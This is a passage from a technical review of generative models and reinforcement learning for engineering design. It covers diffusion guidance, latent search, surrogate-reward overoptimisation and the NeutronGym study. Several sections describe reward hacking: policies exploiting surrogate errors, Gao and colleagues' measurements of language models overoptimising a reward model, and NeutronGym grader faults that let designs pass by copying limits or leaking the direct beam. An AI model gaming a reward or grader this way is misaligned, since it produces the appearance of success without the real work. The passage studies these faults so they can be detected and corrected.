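$$\|x - D(z)\|^2 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big)$$

where $q(z|x)$ is a narrow normal distribution that the encoder outputs for each design, and KL measures how far it is from a standard normal distribution. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second packs the designs together around zero, so that a random $z$ decodes to something plausible instead of falling into a gap between them. The results tend to be blurred, because the decoder averages over designs with similar $z$.

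A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator $G$ against a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that a design is real:

$$\min_G \max_D\; E_x[\log D(x)] + E_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

Generative adversarial networks often produce sharper outputs than variational autoencoders, but their training is less stable. The generator can also reach a low loss by repeatedly producing a few convincing designs, a failure called mode collapse.

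Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Training mixes a real design $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from about 1 to about 0 as $t$ increases, and fits a network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ to predict the noise. Generation starts from pure noise. At each step the network's prediction gives an estimate of the clean design,

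$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

and the sampler moves to a slightly less noisy version of it. This takes tens of network evaluations per design. Many models save time by running the diffusion on an autoencoder's latent variables instead of on the full design.

### Conditioning on loads and targets

An engineer usually needs a bracket for particular loads, so the generator must take those loads as input. In *Optimize Any Topology* (2025), Heyrani Nobari, Picard and colleagues trained a latent diffusion model on 2.2 million two-dimensional structures, each paired with the problem it solves. A conventional topology optimiser had designed each structure to be as stiff as possible (minimum compliance) with a limited amount of material. The model receives the loads and supports as lists of points, along with the volume fraction (the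 share of the space that material may fill), the aspect ratio and the cell size.

Classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect of such conditions. Heyrani Nobari and colleagues left out the problem description for half the training samples, so the same network can also generate without one. During generation they combine the two predictions:

$$\hat v = v_\theta(z_t,t\,|\,\varnothing) + w\,\big[v_\theta(z_t,t\,|\,P) - v_\theta(z_t,t\,|\,\varnothing)\big]$$

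Here $v_\theta$ is the denoising direction, $P$ is the problem description and $\varnothing$ is an empty description. A weight $w$ of 1 gives ordinary conditional generation, and a larger weight amplifies the effect of the problem description without using a surrogate model.

The condition can also be a desired result, such as a stiffness or an energy yield. In either case, the generator may not meet it, especially outside the training range. The model in *Physics-Informed Transformer for Real-Time High-Fidelity Topology Optimization* (2026) was trained on structures with volume fractions between 0.3 and 0.5. Within that range, it missed the requested volume by 1 to 3 per cent. For requests below 0.3, it used too much material, staying near 0.3, and for requests above 0.5 it used too little. It performed better when a load was in a position not included in the training data.

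### Pixels, parameters and CAD programs

Topology generators usually produce a grid of pixels or voxels, each with a material density. A grid can represent any layout, but an engineer who wants to move a hole in a grid or surface mesh has to redraw the part first. Shape parameters are easy to edit and can guarantee a smooth outline, but they cannot add a feature that the parameterisation lacks.

Industrial CAD models store the operations that build the part. *Learning-based 3D CAD model generation in mechanical engineering* (Baumeister, Bönsch and colleagues, 2026) reviews 78 publications on generating such models. In a typical command sequence, the program draws a closed loop of lines and arcs on a plane, extrudes it into a solid, and adds the solid to others or subtracts it from them. The engineer can later change the dimensions in each command, and the rest of the part updates. A transformer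 can generate the sequence much as it would a sentence, by predicting each command from the earlier ones. Other methods generate the faces and edges of the finished solid, or code for a CAD program.

Small errors matter more in a CAD program than in a density grid. A slightly wrong density blurs an edge, but a loop that doesn't close has no interior to extrude, and the whole part may fail to build. Programs are also harder to evaluate because different command sequences can produce the same solid.

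These generators mostly learn what parts look like. Baumeister and colleagues write that meeting design requirements and functional constraints is a major open problem, and that the available data sets often lack the complexity of real parts. A generated bracket may therefore be easy to edit but too weak for its load.

### Three ways to add performance

The simplest method is to generate many designs, score them with a surrogate and keep the best. It works with any generator and needs no gradients, but the gains from drawing more samples diminish quickly. If predicted performance is normally distributed, the best of 20 samples averages 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 only 3.2. Selection also favours designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates, though if the samples resemble the training data, the surrogate is at least being used where its error has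 been measured.

*Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* describes a successful use of a generative model to design laser pulses that compress a pellet of fusion fuel. Each pulse lasts about three nanoseconds and is represented by 256 power values. The researchers trained the generator on simulations from a data set of one million. For each of 60 pulses that already performed well, they generated 20 candidates, requesting 10 per cent more energy yield. They rejected any that used more laser energy than the original or differed too much from it in frequency content, and kept the remaining one with the highest predicted yield.

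In the simulator, the chosen pulses gave an average gain of 17.7 per cent with a diffusion model, and 86 per cent of them exceeded the 10 per cent target. With a deterministic network, the gain was only 2.8 per cent, possibly because the network offered so little variety to choose from. The study does not list the predicted gains, so the amount of over-prediction is unknown. The simulator is one-dimensional, so it cannot represent an uneven implosion, which could reduce the gain in a real experiment.

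Latent-space search replaces random sampling with an optimiser that adjusts the generator's input:

$$\max_z\; \hat f(G(z)) - \lambda\|z\|^2$$

There are often far fewer latent variables than design variables, which makes the search easier. The penalty is needed because the generator has only learned to decode typical values of $z$, and extreme values can produce nonsensical designs. According to *Generative Optimization* (Regenwetter, Picard and colleagues, 2024), the method also depends on how smooth and compact the latent space is and whether it can represent good designs.

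The laser-pulse paper tested a latent search as a baseline for its diffusion model. The search's pulses missed the requested outcomes by 2.6 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent for the diffusion model, but different runs for the same request gave nearly identical pulses, with an average distance between them of 0.01, against 0.64 for the diffusion model. The 2.6 per cent may understate the search's true error, because the same surrogate guided the search and measured the error.

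The surrogate can also steer a diffusion model while it removes noise. A common form of the guided update replaces the predicted noise with

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - w\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\hat f(\hat x_0)$$

The network's prediction moves the sample towards plausible designs, and the added gradient moves it towards higher predicted performance. Ideally, the result is a sample from a distribution proportional to $p(x)\,e^{w\hat f(x)}$, where $p(x)$ is the distribution of existing designs. Guidance can reach good designs that plain sampling would rarely produce. However, it requires a differentiable surrogate, and the gradient is unreliable in the early steps, when $\hat x_0$ is still a blurred average of many designs.

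In the one-variable example from earlier, the true performance is $100-4(x-5)^2$ and the surrogate is the line $8+24x$. If the existing designs are normally distributed around $x=2$ with a standard deviation of 1, guidance with weight $w$ moves the average of the samples to $2+24w$ and leaves their spread unchanged.

| Guidance weight $w$ | Average $x$ | Average prediction | Average true performance |
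|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 56 | 60 |
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 85 | 83 |
| 0.125 | 5.0 | 128 | 96 |
| 0.25 | 8.0 | 200 | 60 |

With a moderate weight, the samples improve and the predictions are roughly right. At $w = 0.25$, the average sample is six standard deviations from the middle of the data and is no longer a real improvement. The predictions keep rising, so the engineer could not detect the failure from them. As $w$ grows, the surrogate's gradient outweighs the diffusion model's pull toward the data, and the method becomes the unrestricted gradient search that failed before. A real diffusion model may do worse than this ideal one, because its noise predictions are also untrained where there is no data. The only safe way to set the weight is to simulate a few samples at several values and stop increasing it when the simulated results stop improving.

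Editing finished pulses by following the surrogate's gradient caused a similar problem in the laser-pulse study. Some steps produced negative power or peaks above the laser's limit, which had to be clipped. Clipping fixes both faults but does not return a pulse to the region where the surrogate is accurate.

### The generator as a restraint

A generator can also protect a search from the surrogate's errors. The Deep Physics Prior method of Yang and colleagues is a latent-space search used for this purpose. It looks for a design whose response matches a target $u^*$, and updates the generator's input $q$ instead of the design:

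$$q \leftarrow q - \gamma\,\nabla_q\Big(\|F_\theta(G(q))-u^*\|^2 + \lambda\|q\|^2\Big)$$

where $F_\theta$ is the surrogate and $\gamma$ the step size. Adding random noise to each step gives a range of solutions instead of one. Every design the surrogate sees has passed through the generator, so the optimiser cannot freely adjust single grid points to exploit the surrogate.

In the porous-material experiment described earlier, this restraint gave the lowest error, 0.023, on the continuously varying materials. A generator that mapped the target directly to a material, without any search, had an error of 0.037. An unrestrained gradient search that started from a generated material had an error of 0.134, so starting near the data was not enough on this problem without restraint throughout the search. But on the materials with only two permeability values, the same unrestrained search reduced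 the error from 0.035 to 0.013.

Yang and colleagues also designed lithography masks, the stencils through which light prints a circuit onto a chip. They counted violations, the points where a printed edge misses its target by more than the tolerance. The restrained search scored 0.01, compared with 0.28 for the generator alone and 0.21 for a numerical optimiser that used the optical equations and took ten times as long as the search. The generator's training masks came from a numerical optimiser, so these results suggest that a restrained search can do better than the examples its generator learned from.

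The paper also bounds the mismatch of the final design $\hat a$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat a) \le \mathcal{L}(a^*) + L_F\,\varepsilon_G + 2\varepsilon_F$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(a^*)$ is the mismatch of the best possible design, $\varepsilon_G$ is the distance from that design to one the generator can produce, $L_F$ limits how steeply the surrogate can change, and $\varepsilon_F$ is the surrogate's largest error on the generator's designs. Restricting the search to the generator's designs helps because $\varepsilon_F$ no longer has to cover every conceivable design. Strictly, the surrogate must also be accurate at the best design, which the stated assumptions do not ensure if the generator cannot produce that design.

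The laser-pulse study applies the restraint during training. Its loss has three parts:

$$\lambda_L\,\mathcal{L} + \lambda_S\,\mathcal{S} + \lambda_P\,\mathcal{P}$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the reconstruction loss, which keeps the output close to real pulses. $\mathcal{S}$ is the difference between the requested outcomes and the surrogate's prediction for the generated pulse, and $\mathcal{P}$ penalises excess laser energy. Without $\mathcal{S}$, the diffusion model's outcome error rose from 1.9 to 4.5 per cent. Shifting weight from $\mathcal{L}$ to $\mathcal{S}$ made the pulses more varied, raising the average distance between them from 0.13 at $\lambda_L = 1$ to 0.66 at $\lambda_L = 0.2$.

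Without the reconstruction loss ($\lambda_L = 0$), the model "failed to learn physically viable representations", and the researchers left that run out of their results. The paper interprets this as the generator exploiting the surrogate, which is consistent with the failure, but it devotes only one sentence to the run and gives no figures. A simpler possible explanation is that the model never began to learn. The researchers normally begin training with the reconstruction loss alone, because an untrained generator produces incoherent pulses for which the surrogate's predictions mean little.

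With the reconstruction loss in place, the surrogate's estimate of the diffusion model's outcome error, 1.9 per cent, was close to the simulator's 2.1 per cent. The model's pulses were also no further from the training data than held-out pulses, with average distances to the nearest training pulse of 0.70 and 0.71 respectively. That test used ordinary requests, so it does not show how far the higher-yield pulses had moved from the training data.

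A generator that keeps the search safe in this way may also exclude designs far better than those in the data. If the best design is unlike anything in the training set, $\varepsilon_G$ is large and the search will not find it, however long it runs. Regenwetter and colleagues warn of the same bias even when a generator only supplies the starting point, because the optimiser may settle near the familiar designs. An engineer who can run more simulations can first search within the generator's designs, then remove that restriction and continue from the result with the real solver.

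### Invalid and repetitive designs

In the *EngiBench* airfoil experiment, Felten and colleagues trained three generators with ten random seeds each, generated 50 airfoils per seed and tried to simulate them all.

| Generator | Share of simulations that failed | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GAN | 0.304 | 0.167 |
| Diffusion model | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| BézierGAN | 0.014 | 0.027 |

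Most failures occurred during meshing, often because the outline had breaks or noisy points. BézierGAN avoids many of these failures by building the outline from Bézier curves, which are smooth by construction. The diffusion model's low failure rate is weak evidence of its quality, because mode collapse had made its airfoils nearly identical, and a generator can reach a failure rate of zero by repeating one valid airfoil.

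The experiment supports building known geometry into the generator, but it does not establish that BézierGAN beats diffusion. The difference between their failure rates is within the variation between seeds, and the paper gives conflicting training lengths. The main text gives 2,500 passes through the data for every model, while the appendix gives 5,000 for the GANs and 100 for diffusion. A successful simulation also does not show whether the airfoil has low drag.

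The corresponding fault in topology generation is disconnected material. In *Latent Space Diffusion for Topology Optimization* (2025), 7.4 per cent of the generated structures contained floating pieces. The paper excludes designs with large compliance errors from its average, so the average describes only the successful ones. *TopoMamba* (2026) reports both the mean and the median error, which is better because a large gap between them shows that a few designs have very large errors.

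### Missed limits and misleading similarity

Felten and colleagues also compared three generators on beams, heat conductors and optical devices. They measured similarity to the data with the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of designs that is zero when their distributions match. To measure performance, they started a conventional optimiser from each generated design and added up, over all steps, the gap between the optimiser's result and the best known result. Lower values are better in every row of the table.

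| Problem and measure | GAN | Conditional GAN | Conditional diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beams, over the material limit | 94% | 68% | 99.8% |
| Heat conductors, over the material limit | 96% | 75% | 100% |
| Heat conductors, distance from the data | 0.084 | 0.368 | 0.183 |
| Heat conductors, total shortfall (thousandths) | 2.56 | 1.38 | 6.44 |
| Optical devices, distance from the data | 0.311 | 0.900 | 0.053 |
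| Optical devices, total shortfall | 944 | 974 | 919 |

The generators' designs exceeded the material limit most of the time, even when the limit was an input. Felten and colleagues could not explain the diffusion model's result, and they warn that they did little tuning. The violations may be partly because optimised structures usually use all the material allowed, so a generator that copies them with small random errors would exceed the limit about half the time. Even a tiny excess counts as a violation in the table. Requesting slightly less material than the limit would reduce the violations caused by these small errors.

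A design's similarity to the data is an unreliable guide to its performance. On the heat conductors, the conditional GAN's designs were the least similar to the data but gave the optimiser the best starting points, whereas on the optical devices the most similar designs were also the best. Similarity is unreliable partly because a beam with a thin crack through its main member differs from a good beam by only a few pixels, yet may carry almost no load.

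A generator can make a structure stiffer by using more material than allowed, so reported performance needs to be checked for this. *Diffusion Transformers with Hybrid Conditioning for Structural Optimization* (2026) did so and found no strong correlation between errors in compliance and errors in volume. Most designs were slightly less stiff than the conventional optimiser's, but a few were stiffer and used less material, which is possible because the conventional optimiser finds only a local optimum.

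A short run of that optimiser can also improve generated designs. *OAT3D* (Chen, Thiamchaiboonthawee and colleagues, 2026) uses such a run to finish three-dimensional structures that may fill only 5 to 30 per cent of the available space. With so little material, a structure consists of thin members, and losing one can disconnect the load.

The extra run takes up much of the time that generation saves. Chen and colleagues' model generates a raw structure 45 times faster than the optimiser designs one, but reaching a compliance within 5 per cent of the optimiser's takes ten further steps, which reduces the overall speed-up to 3.65 times. Generating the training data took about 51,800 GPU-hours, so at that speed-up the model would have to solve roughly three million problems to save as much computing time. Other teams can use the published data, but a team that has to generate its own data for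 a single part would do better to run the optimiser.

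## Training a design policy by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy that an engineer can reuse on similar problems, but training it usually takes thousands of scored designs. If the scores contain a consistent error, the policy learns to exploit that error and continues to do so on later problems.

### Design as a sequence of decisions

The usual formulation is a Markov decision process. At step $t$, the state $s_t$ is the design so far and the action $a_t$ is the next change to it. The policy $\pi_\theta(a|s)$, usually a neural network with weights $\theta$, gives the probability of each action. Each action earns a reward $r_t$, and training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the expected return

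$$J(\theta) = E_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can give later rewards less weight. Some policies build a design piece by piece, while others edit a complete one.

| Problem | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | Current values of the 18 variables | A small change to some of them | Change in lift-to-drag ratio |
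| Battery cooling plate | Current channel layout | Which region to redraw | Improvement in a score for temperature and pressure |
| Chip layout | Partly filled chip | Position of the next block | An estimate of layout quality, after the last block |
| Machine written as a program | Task description and program so far | Next word or symbol | Simulated performance of the finished machine |

The last row shows the form used for language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reward is typically zero until the text is complete, so the training algorithm has to identify which of several hundred words made the design good or bad.

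Small choices in the reward can change what the policy learns. If the airfoil's reward is the change in lift-to-drag ratio and $\gamma$ is 1, the rewards add up to the final ratio minus the initial one, so undoing and repeating a change adds nothing to the total. If the engineer sets negative rewards to zero, perhaps to encourage exploration, the policy can collect unlimited reward by alternating between a bad airfoil and a good one.

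A policy has to repay the evaluations spent on its training. If training takes $C$ evaluations, an optimiser needs $n_{\text{opt}}$ for each new problem and the trained policy needs $n_\pi$, training saves evaluations only after

$$N > \frac{C}{n_{\text{opt}} - n_\pi}$$

problems. For a single bracket, this almost never happens. The case is better for a company that designs hundreds of similar guides, heat exchangers or chips, provided the new problems resemble those in training.

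### The group-relative update

Many recent projects train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several designs for the same task, a simulator or surrogate scores them, and each design's advantage is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. In its simplest form, the update for a group of $G$ designs $y_i$ is

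$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i|s) - \beta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)\right]$$

The first term makes designs with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. The second term limits how far the policy moves from its starting version $\pi_0$. The group's average reward replaces the second network that older methods train to predict the expected reward from each state.

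Suppose a neutron beam's width and spread must both match a target within 5 per cent. *NeutronGym* gives a design that simulates successfully a reward of $0.75 + 0.25\min(q,2)$, where $q$ is the tolerance divided by the design's largest error. The table compares this reward with one that is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, using four designs that all miss the target.

| Largest error | Graded reward | Advantage | Pass/fail reward | Advantage |
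|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.775 | −1.16 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.813 | −0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.875 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| 6% | 0.958 | 1.49 | 0 | 0 |

With the graded reward, the model learns to favor the fourth design even though it fails, whereas the pass/fail reward gives every design in the group the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. *OceanCoder* (2026) trains a language model to write ocean-engineering simulations. It uses groups of four programs and gives a program a reward of 0.4 if it runs but fails the engineering checks, and 1 if it passes them all.

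If four designs are almost equally good, dividing by $\sigma_r$ turns tiny differences in reward into advantages as large as those in the table, so the policy can learn from simulation noise. *NeutronGym* ignores groups whose reward standard deviation is below 0.001, but a noisier simulator would need a higher threshold.

### Where the reward comes from

A simulator gives the most trustworthy reward, if it is fast enough to use in training. It can still have errors or omit important physics, and a policy can exploit these flaws, just as tree search exploited those in the solar-panel ray tracer.

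A surrogate is often the only practical choice because simulation takes too long. *Risk-Aware Generative Inpainting for Optimized Design Editing of EV Battery Cooling Channels* (Jeong, Lee and Kang, 2026) reports that one CFD run for the cooling plates takes about ten minutes on 64 cores. At that rate, scoring the study's roughly one million candidate layouts would have taken about 19 years, whereas the surrogate takes milliseconds per layout.

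A language model can also write the reward as a program. Eureka, which researchers at NVIDIA and several universities introduced in 2023, gives a language model the code of a robot simulator and a description of the task. The model writes several candidate reward functions, and the system trains a policy on each and returns the results to the model for another attempt. The system selects the best reward using a separate measure of task success that the language model does not write. In engineering design, the model could write the rules for partial credit when designing a bracket, while a fixed calculation of stress and mass would score the finished part. If the model wrote both, a misunderstanding of the task could go unnoticed.

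Testing a written reward is slow because it requires training a policy. One run of Eurekaverse, a related system that writes training environments, takes about 24 hours on eight GPUs, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that act on the physical world. Using a model to judge the result directly is faster but less reliable. In one test the survey cites, the best of 13 vision-language models had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 at telling successes from failures, where guessing scores 0.5. These figures come from robotics, and judging a part's strength from a picture could well be harder than seeing whether a gripper has dropped a pot.

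### How a policy learns the surrogate's errors

With a surrogate $\hat f$ as the reward, training follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta E[\hat f(x)] = \nabla_\theta E[f(x)] + \nabla_\theta E[\hat f(x)-f(x)]$$

The first term raises true performance and the second raises the surrogate's over-prediction. Near the best design the policy can reach, the first term approaches zero, but the second need not. Random simulation noise averages out over many samples, but a frozen surrogate, which is not refitted during training, returns the same error every time it scores the same design, so the policy is optimized for the error as if it were real performance.

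In the earlier one-variable example, the surrogate is the line $8+24x$ and the true performance is $100-4(x-5)^2$. Suppose the policy proposes values of $x$ from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation 1, and $m$ starts at 2. The expected prediction is $8+24m$, so training keeps raising $m$ and the training curve rises throughout. The expected true performance is $96-4(m-5)^2$, which climbs from 60 to 96 as $m$ goes from 2 to 5, then falls back to 60 as $m$ reaches 8.

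Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models that answer questions and follow instructions. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide the true scores. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller reward models on 90 per cent of the labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models. The score from the 6-billion-parameter model first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept increasing.

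They describe the true score as a function of $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$, the distance from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta_g d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta_g\ln d)$$

The first formula applies to best-of-$n$ selection, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one, and the second applies to reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta_g$ differ between the two. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta_g$ for best-of-$n$ selection and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta_g-1}$ for reinforcement learning. It falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-$n$ selection and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula to data with up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they later tested 60,000.

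Gao and colleagues link $\alpha$ to selection and $\beta_g$ to extrapolation. Under their assumptions about random errors, selection makes the true score rise more slowly than the predicted one but never makes it fall, so they attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta_g$ and so allowed more optimisation. A larger policy started from a higher score, but its true score peaked at nearly the same distance.

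The pattern should carry over to surrogates for physical designs, but the constants will not. Engineers would most like to know how much optimisation is safe for a given amount of training data. More data helped in the 2022 study, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the study found no explicit law for this relationship.

### Limiting and refreshing

The penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)$ keeps the policy near its starting point. In the one-variable example, the KL term is $(m-2)^2/2$, and the best penalised policy has mean $m = 2+24/\beta$. This mean is 5, the true optimum, when $\beta = 8$, and it rises to 8 when $\beta = 4$. The diffusion model gave the same means with guidance weights of 1/8 and 1/4, because both methods target a distribution proportional to $\pi_0(x)\,e^{\hat f(x)/\beta}$.

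The right penalty weight depends on where the surrogate is wrong, which cannot be determined from the surrogate alone. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty affected the true score in the same way as stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. At a given distance from the starting policy, the penalty raised the predicted score but not the true score, which widened the gap between them. An engineer can therefore get much of the same protection by simulating a sample of the policy's designs at regular intervals and stopping training when their average simulated score no longer rises.

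Those simulations can also refresh the surrogate. If the engineer refits it $k$ times at equal distances along the way, and the constants stay the same each time, the formula of Gao and colleagues becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta_g\ln d+\beta_g\ln k)$$

Refreshing the surrogate adds $\beta_g d\ln k$ to the true score. This reduces the loss from extrapolation but leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, so predictions for the selected designs remain somewhat too high. The gain cannot grow indefinitely with $k$ because the formula breaks down for very short stages. Gao and colleagues did not test the predicted gain with real refits.

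*Reinforcement Learning for Accelerated Aerodynamic Shape Optimisation* (2025) trains a policy to search for better aerodynamic shapes. The policy moves step by step on a grid of shape parameters and receives a reward interpolated from earlier flow simulations. Whenever the search finds a new best shape, the program simulates it and adds the result to the interpolation data.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Training Using Simulation Surrogate Models* (2026) describes two other arrangements. An engineer can train the policy on a surrogate and fine-tune it in the full simulation, or train it in the simulation first and fit a surrogate to the states it visited. The second arrangement makes retraining quick when the objective changes. However, a new objective may lead the policy to designs it never visited in the original training, so the retrained policy needs to be checked in the simulation.

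### A surrogate-trained editor checked with CFD

Jeong and colleagues trained a design policy for cooling plates on surrogate scores and then checked its advantage in the simulator, which few studies have done. The plate has one continuous channel drawn on a grid of one-centimetre squares. A diffusion model redraws a chosen region and keeps the rest, and the program rejects any edit that breaks the channel. Because the diffusion model gives a different result each time, the policy predicts a range of outcomes for each region. The engineer can then choose between the best average improvement and more consistent results.

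The policy outperformed random editing in most of the seven configurations tested, and it kept its advantage when Jeong and colleagues evaluated the edited plates with CFD. They also found no statistical association between the advantage and the surrogate's error. If the policy had been exploiting the surrogate, its advantage should have been largest where the surrogate was least accurate. The setup gave the policy little opportunity to do this, because a fixed generator made every edit and each run had only 20 steps. Random editing is a weak baseline, so the study is better evidence that the surrogate was safe to use in this role than that the policy is strong.

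Jeong and colleagues first tried temporal-difference learning, which trains a network partly on its own predictions of later rewards, but it made the predicted ranges less accurate. They replaced it with ordinary regression on recorded edits, so the final policy was not trained by reinforcement learning in the strict sense. This simpler method is worth trying first when the surrogate can score a large set of single edits in advance.

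Another approach uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune the generator itself. Each denoising step of a diffusion model is an action, and the reward is the score of the finished design. *A Reward-Directed Diffusion Framework for Generative Design Optimization* (2025) argues that fine-tuning a trained generator avoids the many evaluations that reinforcement learning needs when it starts from a random design. The generator initially produces realistic designs, but if a frozen surrogate provides the reward, the surrogate's over-prediction can still grow as training moves the generator away from those designs.

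### NeutronGym

NeutronGym, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, computes its reward with McStas, the standard program for simulating neutron instruments. McStas is fast enough to use directly in training, since it traces 100,000 neutron rays through a design in about 33 milliseconds. In the main task family, a language model sets the entrance width, exit width and mirror coating of a neutron guide. It has ten turns, with feedback from the simulator, to match the beam width and angular spread of a hidden design within 5 per cent. The test tasks use longer guides than the training tasks.

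The reward has four levels. A design earns 0.25 for valid parameters, another 0.25 if a short simulation finishes, and another 0.25 if enough neutrons reach the detector. The rest of the reward depends on how closely the design matches the target. Ding and Do trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 300 tasks. Each of the 220 updates used scores for eight proposals in each of eight situations. The table gives results on 300 held-out tasks, except that Ding and Do tested the fixed designs and lookups on 150 tasks and the frontier models on only the first 100 held-out tasks.

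| Method | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Best single design or lookup, used without a model | 4.0% |
| Untrained 8B model | 11.3% |
| Untrained 32B model | 11.3% |
| Coordinate descent, 10 simulations | 13.3% |
| 8B model trained with a pass/fail reward | 16.7% |
| Closed-form optics formula, no search | 27.7% |
| 8B model trained with the graded reward, second seed | 69.0% |
| Coordinate descent, 30 simulations | 73.7% |
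| 8B model trained with the graded reward, first seed | 76.7% |
| Formula, then coordinate descent, 10 simulations | 81.0% |
| Two frontier models, no training on the task | 98–99% |

Coordinate descent, a classical search that adjusts one variable at a time, passed 81 per cent of the tasks when it started from the optics formula. The trained model passed 77 per cent, and the difference could be due to chance. Ding and Do conclude that the model recovered the physics from reward alone, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the gain itself. The formula solves 28 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt, while the trained model solves none and succeeds only after seeing simulation results. The model may have learned to correct designs efficiently without learning the relationship behind the formula.

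Training did not save computing time here. Coordinate descent with 30 simulations does about as well as the trained model with ten, and needs only about a second of simulation. The training runs scored about 14,000 proposals, and the untrained model took about 2,800 turns before that, so saving 20 simulations per task would offset these evaluations only after about 850 tasks. Training also took 3.5 hours on a data-centre GPU. If each simulation took an hour, saving 20 of them per task would be valuable, but running 17,000 for training would probably be impractical.

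Without partial credit, the success rate fell by 60 percentage points because pass/fail rewards rarely differed within a group. In the training records, typically fewer than one of the eight groups in an update had any difference in reward, compared with five to seven under the graded reward. Each type of reward was tested in only one run, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of credit for reaching a level from that of credit for coming close to the target. Credit for closeness may matter more, since even the untrained model reached the third level in every episode.

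The method also worked on three other task families, each with one training run, with gains of 18 to 53 points. But it was unstable. A model trained on three families together passed 55 per cent of the tasks in one family, while a repeat that changed only the random seed passed 2.3 per cent. Training on the model's own successful attempts, a common alternative, lowered its success rate on an earlier task from 40 to 31 per cent.

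The success rate on a separate set of held-out tasks rose from 50 per cent after 120 updates to 73 per cent after 220, then fell to 57 per cent after 340, while the training reward kept rising. The reward came from the simulator, so surrogate error cannot explain the drop. The model may have become too specialised to its 300 training tasks, although one run is not enough to establish this. The remedy is to use performance on held-out tasks to decide when to stop training.

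### Nine faults in the reward and tasks

Ding and Do found nine faults in their scoring and task generation:

| What happened | Correction |
|---|---|
| A search for maximum signal let the direct beam past the beamstop, which is meant to block it | Upper and lower limits on the width of the detector pattern |
| The simulator's optimiser ignored its bounds and chose a width of 2.1 metres | Comparison searches that enforce bounds and constraints |
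| The best of 30 noisy results missed its own target when simulated again | A second simulation of every selected optimum |
| The grader mistook a diagnostic monitor for the detector and failed correct instruments | Matching monitors by role and position |
| A legitimate design appeared to break a conservation law because only 250 neutron events were counted | Applying that check only when there are enough events |
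| The widest pinholes passed 8 of 25 tasks through the direct-beam leak, once with 11,992 times the target signal | A geometric check before simulation |
| One fixed design passed about half the tasks in each of two families | Separate limits and baselines for each task, and a test of fixed designs |
| Copying two limits from the task description passed 96 per cent of the tasks | Reporting the copying rule beside the trained model |
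| In a quarter of the tasks for a curved guide, the hidden design filtered nothing, so any transparent guide matched | Requiring hidden designs to remove 25 to 85 per cent of the beam |

Only some of the nine cases fit the paper's description of them as "ways to score without designing anything". The monitor mix-up and the false alarm about the conservation law penalised correct designs, while the runaway optimiser and the lucky result distorted the targets. Both kinds matter in training, because a policy also learns to avoid good designs that the grader wrongly rejects.

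Reinforcement learning raised the 8B model from 18 to 99 per cent on that family, but the copying rule did just as well without a model. The gain was nearly a false success. Ding and Do therefore test every family without a model before training. They try fixed designs, including each task's solution on all the other tasks, and rules that calculate an answer from numbers in the description. They reject a family if copying works or if the upper end of the confidence interval for the best fixed design's pass rate is above 20 per cent. They allow formulas that require real knowledge of the physics, and report those results beside the model's.

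Ding and Do dropped four task designs, though they kept one of them for evaluation only. They write that all four failed these tests, but an early guide family with targets that were too easy predates the tests, and the faulty curved-guide family passed them. The curved-guide family's best fixed design solved only 11 per cent of the tasks, but many slightly different transparent guides solved the same faulty quarter of them. Ding and Do noticed this only when they saw how often successful attempts reused the same design. An engineer can copy these checks with little effort by scoring the baseline part, the largest and smallest allowed parts and a few simple rules before training anything.

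The conservation-law check uses the fact that passive optics cannot concentrate neutrons beyond a certain density in position and angle. The intensity at a detector must satisfy

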